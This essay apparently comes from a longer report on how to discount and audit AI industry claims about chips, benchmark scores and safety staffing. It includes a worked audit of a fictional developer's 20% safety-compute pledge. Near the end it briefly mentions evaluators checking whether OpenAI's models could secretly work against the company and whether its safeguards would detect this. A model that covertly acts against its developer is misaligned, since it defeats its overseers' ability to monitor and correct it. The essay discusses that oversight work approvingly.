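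Spending more on inference can have a similar effect, especially when a program can check repeated attempts. Resources can also yield more over time, as H100s did when Nvidia updated their software during 2024.

Secrecy can also make published figures too low. Smugglers don't report their sales, so an official count of China's chips may miss hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so the best system in existence can be missing from public leaderboards. Xu and colleagues point out that selection also makes scores too low at the bottom of a leaderboard, because among equally good models, the ones ranked there tend to have been unlucky.

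Whether to raise or lower a published benchmark score therefore depends on the decision. A company that wants to hand its bookkeeping to a model should lower the score to allow for unfamiliar work and mistakes that nobody catches. A regulator who wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a power station should raise the same score, because attackers can spend months finding better tools and need to succeed only once.

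### Starting from similar cases

When nobody has measured the gap for a particular claim, an analyst can start with how similar claims turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, developed this method into reference class forecasting. He built on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who observed that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect the record of similar projects.

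Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Flyvbjerg compared the budgets of past projects with their final costs and calculated how much planners should add to a new estimate. For a railway, they had to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. A £100 million estimate therefore becomes £140 million or £157 million, depending on how much risk the government will accept. ERCOT similarly applied a steeper discount to its fee income than to its transmission plans.

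To correct a claim about AI, the analyst chooses a reference class, finds its realization rate, adjusts for what is known about the case, and gives the result as a range. In an invented example, a developer announces 200 megawatts by December 2027. Developers with signed grid contracts have delivered 60% of such capacity on time. This developer has finished three of its four earlier projects on time, and all four were about the same size.

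Four projects are too few to rely on, so the analyst pulls the developer's record toward the class average. If the class counts for as much as eight projects, the estimate is:

(8 × 0.60 + 3) ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.65

The choice of eight is a judgment about how much developers differ, and the class should count for less if they differ a lot. Satellite images then show cooling equipment already in place, which most projects in the class didn't have this long before their due date. The analyst raises the estimate to 0.75 and keeps a range of 0.5 to 0.95. The forecast is 150 megawatts, with a range of 100 to 190.

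Only something that sets this case apart from the class justifies an adjustment. The developer's confidence doesn't count, because the developers who delivered late were presumably confident too.

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui challenged Flyvbjerg's work, arguing that cost overruns look much larger when researchers measure them from an early budget, set before planners have settled what to build. They also disputed that his data show deliberate deception by planners. The dispute over the starting point also applies to AI. A data center that opens at half its announced size may have failed to get power, or its owner may have split the project in two. Counting both cases as a 50% shortfall gives a realization rate that mixes failure with a change of plan.

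Every project also belongs to many classes. An AI data center in Texas could be grouped with other data centers, with other large Texas construction projects, or with its owner's earlier sites. The rates for these classes may differ widely, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. If two or three reasonable classes give 40%, 55% and 75%, the forecast should span that whole range, because reporting only one figure hides most of the uncertainty. Data from 2022 may also be a poor guide to 2027, when developers order more equipment in advance but compete for scarcer power.

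Publishers can also adjust their claims in response to the correction. If readers halve every announced figure, a developer gains by doubling its own, while readers underestimate an honest developer by half. Keeping a separate record for each publisher reduces this problem, because readers can then apply a larger discount to developers that inflate their claims.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

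Most claims need several corrections, and their uncertainties combine in a way that is easy to get wrong. Suppose three factors each have a median of 0.5 and a 90% range from 0.25 to 1. Each could easily be half or twice its median. The median of the product is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Multiplying the three low ends gives 0.016, and multiplying the three high ends gives 1. That range is right only if the factors move together, so that when one is at its lowest the others are too. If they are independent, one factor's bad luck will often meet another's good luck, and the range is narrower. For factors with this symmetrical "half or twice" uncertainty (a lognormal distribution), the spread grows with the square root of the number of factors:

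2^√3 ≈ 3.3

Dividing and multiplying 0.125 by 3.3 gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.42. For a headline figure of 100,000 chips, the results are:

| How the factors behave | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12,500 chips | 4,000 to 42,000 chips |
| Moving together | 12,500 chips | 1,600 to 100,000 chips |

Real cases usually lie in between. A company short of cash may open its site late, rent out most of the chips and have too few engineers to run the rest well, which lowers the existence, access and performance factors at once. Factors can also offset each other, as when staff work the chips harder because few are running.

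Under the lognormal distribution, each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding 1. That is acceptable for a factor that converts units or adjusts for a harness, but the share of a company's chips that goes to its safety team can't exceed 1. A forecaster should cap a factor like that at 1, which slightly lowers the top of the range.

Knowing one factor exactly helps less than one might hope. If the analyst learns that the existence factor is 0.5 and the other two remain independent, the range narrows only to 0.05–0.33. But when one factor is much more uncertain than the others, nearly all the benefit comes from investigating that one.

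The median can also mislead someone who adds up many claims. A few cases turn out far above it, so the average combined factor is higher, about 0.16 if the three factors are independent and 0.28 if they move together. A forecaster who multiplied a whole country's announced chips by the median, 0.125, would underestimate the total.

### Counting one defect twice

An easy way to avoid counting a delay twice is to write every factor as a fraction. If the existence factor is "chips running ÷ chips announced", the access factor has to be "chips the team may use ÷ chips running". If the access factor were "chips the team may use ÷ chips announced", both factors would include the delay.

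Double counting is harder to notice when someone has already applied a discount. Musk's forecast of about 15 gigawatts, for example, already allowed for late projects. Multiplying it by a realization rate for announced projects would count the lateness again, so the rate applies to his original target of 20 gigawatts. Similarly, suppose a researcher finds that leading models do 70% as well on customers' work as on a public benchmark. The 70% already reflects the luck in those models' published scores, so subtracting another point for the winner's curse would be a small error. Adding separate discounts for the harness, contamination and unfamiliar tasks could be a much larger error, because the 70% already includes the effects of all three.

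Directly measuring the ratio of the actual result to the headline figure is better than multiplying several guessed factors, provided the measured case is similar enough to the new one. The separate factors are more useful when one of them has changed since the measurement.

### What a correction does to a trend

Many forecasts depend on how fast something is growing, and correcting every figure by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If a company's announced computing power grows from 100 to 300 units in a year and 40% of it is usable both times, the usable amount also triples, from 40 to 120.

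If a headline figure triples from 100 to 300 in a year while the usable share falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the usable amount grows only 2.25-fold, from 40 to 90. If the share instead rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the usable amount grows fourfold. For forecasting a trend, it therefore matters more whether the correction is changing than how large it is. A leaderboard that always overstates the winner's score by one point still shows progress correctly, but if developers test more variants each year, some of the apparent progress comes from additional luck.

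A constant factor does change when a trend reaches a given level. With a factor of 0.4, the usable amount has to wait until the headline figure is 2.5 times the target. At threefold growth a year, that takes about ten months:

log 2.5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.83 years

At 20% growth a year, the same factor would mean a five-year wait. For the fastest-growing figures in AI, even a large downward correction delays a forecast date by less than a year, as long as the growth continues and the factor stays the same.

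## How a claim can be audited

A correction based on similar cases is only an estimate, because the analyst can't see the company's records. An auditor who can see them can often measure the same quantity directly. Financial auditors already do this for claims about money, and their method of splitting a claim into separate tests also works for claims about chips, scores and staff.

### What to test

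A company that publishes its accounts makes several assertions. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, sorts them into five categories: existence, completeness, rights and obligations, valuation or allocation, and presentation. Auditors also use the term "cut-off" for whether an item belongs to the stated period. The standard treats dates as part of existence, but AI figures go out of date so quickly that cut-off should be tested separately.

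| Assertion | Chips | Benchmark score | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Are the chips installed and working? | Did the run take place as described? | Does each person really work there? |
| Completeness | Does the total include rented chips and other sites? | Does the report include discarded runs? | Does the count include contractors and safety work on other teams? |
| Rights | Who may use the chips, and for how long? | Can customers buy the version that took the test? | Who decides what these people work on? |
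| Valuation | At which number format and utilization? | With which harness and scoring rule? | How many full-time equivalents, with what experience? |
| Cut-off | Were they running on the stated date? | Which versions of the model and the test? | Did they work there on that date, or all year? |

The remaining PCAOB category, presentation, concerns whether the company has properly classified and described each item. For AI figures, that mostly means defining the unit.

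A company that leaves out some of its chips understates its total computing power, which it has little reason to do. But the same omission overstates the share going to safety. If safety teams use 10 units of compute and the company counts only 50 of its 100 units, it can report 20% instead of 10%. An auditor checking a percentage therefore has to look for exaggeration in the numerator and omissions in the denominator.

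### What each kind of evidence can exclude

Under the PCAOB standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own. An auditor who relies on records the company produced has to test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so ten managers who all took the 20% figure from the same slide provide no better evidence than one.

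For claims about AI, the evidence falls into four rough grades:

| Evidence | What it can exclude | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement | Very little, unless a false statement would be costly | Errors, favorable definitions, invention |
| Documents shown to an outsider | Claims with no records behind them | Selective or altered documents |
| A test repeated by an outsider | Mistakes and luck in the original result | A special version of the model, or unusual test conditions |
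| Continuing access to records | Arrangements made only for the audit | Activity that never enters the records, or tampering with them |

Repeating a test and checking documents may establish different facts, so repeating the test isn't always better. An outsider who reruns a benchmark can confirm the score but doesn't learn how many other variants the developer tested, which the developer's records of its test runs could show.

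For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to AI companies' most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, including how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR ran its own tests on the models but had to rely on the companies for some of the other information. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. Readers therefore get an outside evaluator's judgment but can't see most of the evidence behind it.

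Continuing access helps because people may behave differently when they know an auditor is watching. A company that expects a one-week inspection could give its safety team extra chips for that week. Doing so for a year would be harder, and the team would have the use of the chips throughout.

### Testing one claim against the records

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, announces that it devoted "20% of compute and 100 people" to safety last quarter. All 20,000 of its chips ran for the full 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours.

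The auditor starts with the allocation ledger, in which managers record each team's compute budget. The budget for the safety teams is 8.64 million chip-hours, exactly 20%. But the logs of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to programs, show that the safety teams' jobs used only 5.4 million.

Next, the auditor looks for missing compute. Invoices show that Larkspur also rented 5,000 chips from a cloud company all quarter and used them only for products. These chips add 10.8 million chip-hours to the total.

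Finally, the auditor draws 200 of the safety teams' jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. The auditor reads the code, talks to the people who ran the jobs, and finds that 50 were ordinary product work, such as adjusting a chatbot's tone.

| Step | Safety chip-hours | Total chip-hours | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in the ledger | 8.64 million | 43.2 million | 20% |
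| Jobs that ran | 5.4 million | 43.2 million | 12.5% |
| Rented chips included | 5.4 million | 54 million | 10% |
| Product work removed | 4.05 million | 54 million | 7.5% |

With a sample of 200, the share of product work is 25%, give or take about 6 points, so safety's share of compute is between 6.9% and 8.1%. That calculation assumes the jobs were sampled at random. The PCAOB standard lets auditors select specific items, such as the largest or most suspicious ones, but not project the results onto the rest. If Larkspur had chosen the 200 jobs, the sample would show almost nothing about the others.

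The ledger and the logs differ by 3.24 million chip-hours. The safety teams may not have needed those hours, or may have been unable to get them. Larkspur's record of requests shows that the teams asked for 8 million chip-hours and managers refused 2.6 million, so refusals account for about 80% of the shortfall.

For the staff claim, payroll records, contracts and start dates confirm the 100 people and 80 FTE from the earlier example. Time records show that a quarter of their hours went to product launches and hiring, which leaves 60 FTE on safety of any kind.

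Each of these records can mislead an auditor in its own way:

| Record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Allocation ledger | Managers can take back a budget without changing the ledger |
| Job scheduler logs | Teams choose the labels for their jobs, and a job can occupy chips without doing anything useful |
| Refused requests | Researchers may stop asking, ask for too much because they expect cuts, or hear "no" in a conversation that nobody records |
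| Payroll | Job titles may not match the work, and contractors are often in a different account |
| Time allocation | People fill in their hours from memory and know which answer their employer prefers |

Comparing the records helps because they tend to be wrong for different reasons. Scheduler logs show who started each job, so the auditor can check whether people listed as safety researchers were mostly running product experiments. Electricity bills and outside estimates from satellite images can reveal chips missing from the logs. Interviews can uncover refusals that were never recorded on a request form, like the ones OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received.

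The audit would be much harder if Larkspur hadn't said which quarter and whose compute it meant. An auditor of OpenAI's 2023 pledge would first have to get the company to define the 20%.

### Verifying computation from the chips up

Scheduler logs come from the company, which could alter them, so researchers have looked for ways to verify computation from the hardware itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, is an early and detailed proposal. It aimed to give governments high confidence that nobody was secretly using large numbers of chips for a training run that broke agreed rules.

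Shavit's scheme has three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can avoid inspection by collecting a large number of untracked ones.

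Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Each check is another chance to find a chip from a hidden run, so the pass@k formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If the run uses 1% of the chips, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding one, assuming each chip in the run has saved a snapshot. A run on 0.1% of the chips would take about 3,000 checks for the same chance, so the approach is much better at catching huge training runs than small ones.

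An inspector can check a developer's account of a training run by starting from one saved version of the model, repeating the next stretch of training on the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved version. Repeating a few random stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. The match won't be perfect, because chips can round and add numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspector has to allow some difference, but not enough for a forged record to pass. This problem is known as proof of learning, and Shavit's design relies on solving a new variant of it.

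Even a perfect version of the scheme would only partly test Larkspur's claim. It could show that a training run happened and how much compute it used, but not whether the purpose was safety. The same run might produce a model that detects deception and a filter that Larkspur sells to customers. Much safety research also consists of running finished models and studying their answers, and auditors can't tell from a snapshot of the weights why someone ran the model.

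*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compute accounting" for systematically tracking what a company does with its computing power. An auditor compares the compute available with the compute used in declared jobs and asks about the difference. A large unexplained remainder could mean that the company doesn't fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult to do well, and expect auditors in less thorough audits to take claims about compute use largely on trust.

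The nonprofit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test software that runs an evaluation inside a protected part of Nvidia H100 chips, so that neither side can see the other's secrets. The trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, an auditor would have to check Larkspur's compute with ordinary logs, invoices and electricity records. This should catch most honest mistakes, but a determined company could probably fool the auditor.

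### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to interpret if it states how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

| Level | Length of the audit | Evidence about compute | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
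|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's written statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Allocation records and samples of logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Compute accounting with cryptographic records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
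| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly have to accept Larkspur's 20%. An AAL-2 auditor could read the ledger and some of the logs, and so would probably discover that the safety teams used much less than their budget. But this auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so Larkspur could still hide the rented chips. Ruling that out takes an AAL-3 audit, or AAL-4 if the company is skilled at deception. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the inspections behind arms control treaties, and say it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

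They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want auditors to examine whole companies. An audit can be right about one model and still give the wrong impression of its developer, which may be using a riskier model internally or may change the audited one a week later. Auditors should therefore list the conditions their findings depend on, and the findings should expire when those conditions no longer hold.

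The costs and dates are rough estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume significant investment begins soon. Many of the paper's contributors work at organizations that conduct such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well but would also benefit if more companies had to pay for it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to punishing a false safety figure. Its text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, bars the AI developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was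 reasonable under the circumstances.

If Larkspur promised in its framework to spend 20% of its compute on preventing catastrophes, and its managers knew the figure was 7.5%, the company could be in legal trouble. If the 20% came from a recruitment post and covered every kind of safety work, a court might not see it as a statement about catastrophic risk. Larkspur could also argue that it had reasonably relied on its ledger.

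SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A large developer has to describe its approach to using third parties and summarize how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it can report that they weren't involved at all. It can also redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

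California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The company under review may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

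AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not negotiate for a job at a company while auditing it, or have interests in it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors can't review their own earlier work and that each report must describe the audit's limitations.

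A "covered" audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. No California law sets a minimum share of compute for safety, so an audit of Larkspur's 20% would probably fall outside both the registration rule and its standards, unless the figure was part of a framework under SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the opening of the registry to 2027. In the order, he also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organizations inside AI companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. These checks could cover a compute pledge if a company had put it in its framework.

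The European Union has stronger powers to demand evidence. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to document how much compute they used in training, and the European Commission can request that documentation. If it isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer for supplying misleading information. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. However, the documentation doesn't cover how a company divides its total compute between safety and everything else.

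### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

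Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. A company could fully comply without anyone checking its claims about compute or staff, and the accord's four commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

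Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more ambitious promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access could help an evaluator reach the ledger, the scheduler logs and the people whose requests were refused.

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided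 what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical post by thezvi, describes the terms. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within it.

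These are serious investigations with much more access than a public benchmark gives. But thezvi argues that this access falls well short of an employee's, because the projects are brief pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and they are limited in whom they can interview. The three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so none is likely to establish what share of compute went to safety.

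Apollo's terms include a useful rule for evidence that an auditor can't publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A similar rule for Larkspur would let readers know that the auditor had asked about refused requests and received no confirmed answer.

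### A precedent for staffing figures

The EU already requires audited staffing figures in a related field, content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must report every six months how many people moderate content for their EU service in each official language, and describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. An independent auditor checks each platform's compliance with the law once a year, at the platform's expense.

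The breakdown by language makes a platform's moderator count much more useful. A user in Estonia needs to know how many of the platform's 2,000 moderators read Estonian. The equivalent for AI safety would be a breakdown of staff, in FTEs, by tasks such as alignment research, misuse prevention, security and policy. It would explain much of the difference between the estimates of 40 and 119 safety staff at Anthropic.

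Such a breakdown can still mislead. If ten moderators each work in three languages and the platform lists them under every one, the rows add up to 30 people. A safety engineer who works on both security and misuse could also appear twice, so companies should also report a total without duplicates. Kinds of research are harder to tell apart than languages. An auditor can test whether someone reads Estonian, but two reasonable auditors may disagree about whether making a model more honest is safety research or product development.

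### Objections to auditing

An AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million, which is a lot for a small developer but trivial for the largest companies. Anthropic pays about that much to rent Colossus 1 for 35 minutes. The shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger problem, because most experienced evaluators work for a few small nonprofits. Auditing Larkspur's ledger and payroll would need fewer of them than auditing the safety of its models, since ordinary accountants could do much of the work.

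Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. A detailed compute ledger would reveal a developer's plans to a rival, and evaluators might later work for that rival. Publishing less than the auditor sees would partly address this. For example, the auditor could confirm that safety received at least 20% of compute without revealing the total. Companies already let outsiders study sensitive documents under strict rules before a merger. Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions, which secure computation can hide from the developer. MINT Research describes a test of a Google model in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. But such methods don't settle every dispute, because to judge a risk, readers may need the information a company most wants to protect.

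Auditors who depend on the audited company for their income have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group and that evaluators opposed such ties in an open letter. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to an oversight board that can punish them, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. They would also require payment from another source at AAL-3. California's ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor may still go easy on a client to be hired again. Having a regulator assign the auditor would remove more of that pressure.

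The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because AI auditing has no objective standards, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raises a related concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), saying it is very difficult to make sure that test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe, but a much weaker one against auditing chip-hours and payroll, where auditors mainly lack an agreed definition of safety work.

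Finally, an audited figure can become a target. If Larkspur has to show 20%, managers can relabel product work as safety or let safety teams run pointless jobs at the end of the quarter. Auditors can make this harder by choosing jobs at random after the quarter ends, asking what each experiment was meant to find out, and reporting refused requests and staff time alongside the percentage. They also need someone who knows the research to tell good experiments from pointless ones, because results alone aren't enough when good experiments often find nothing.
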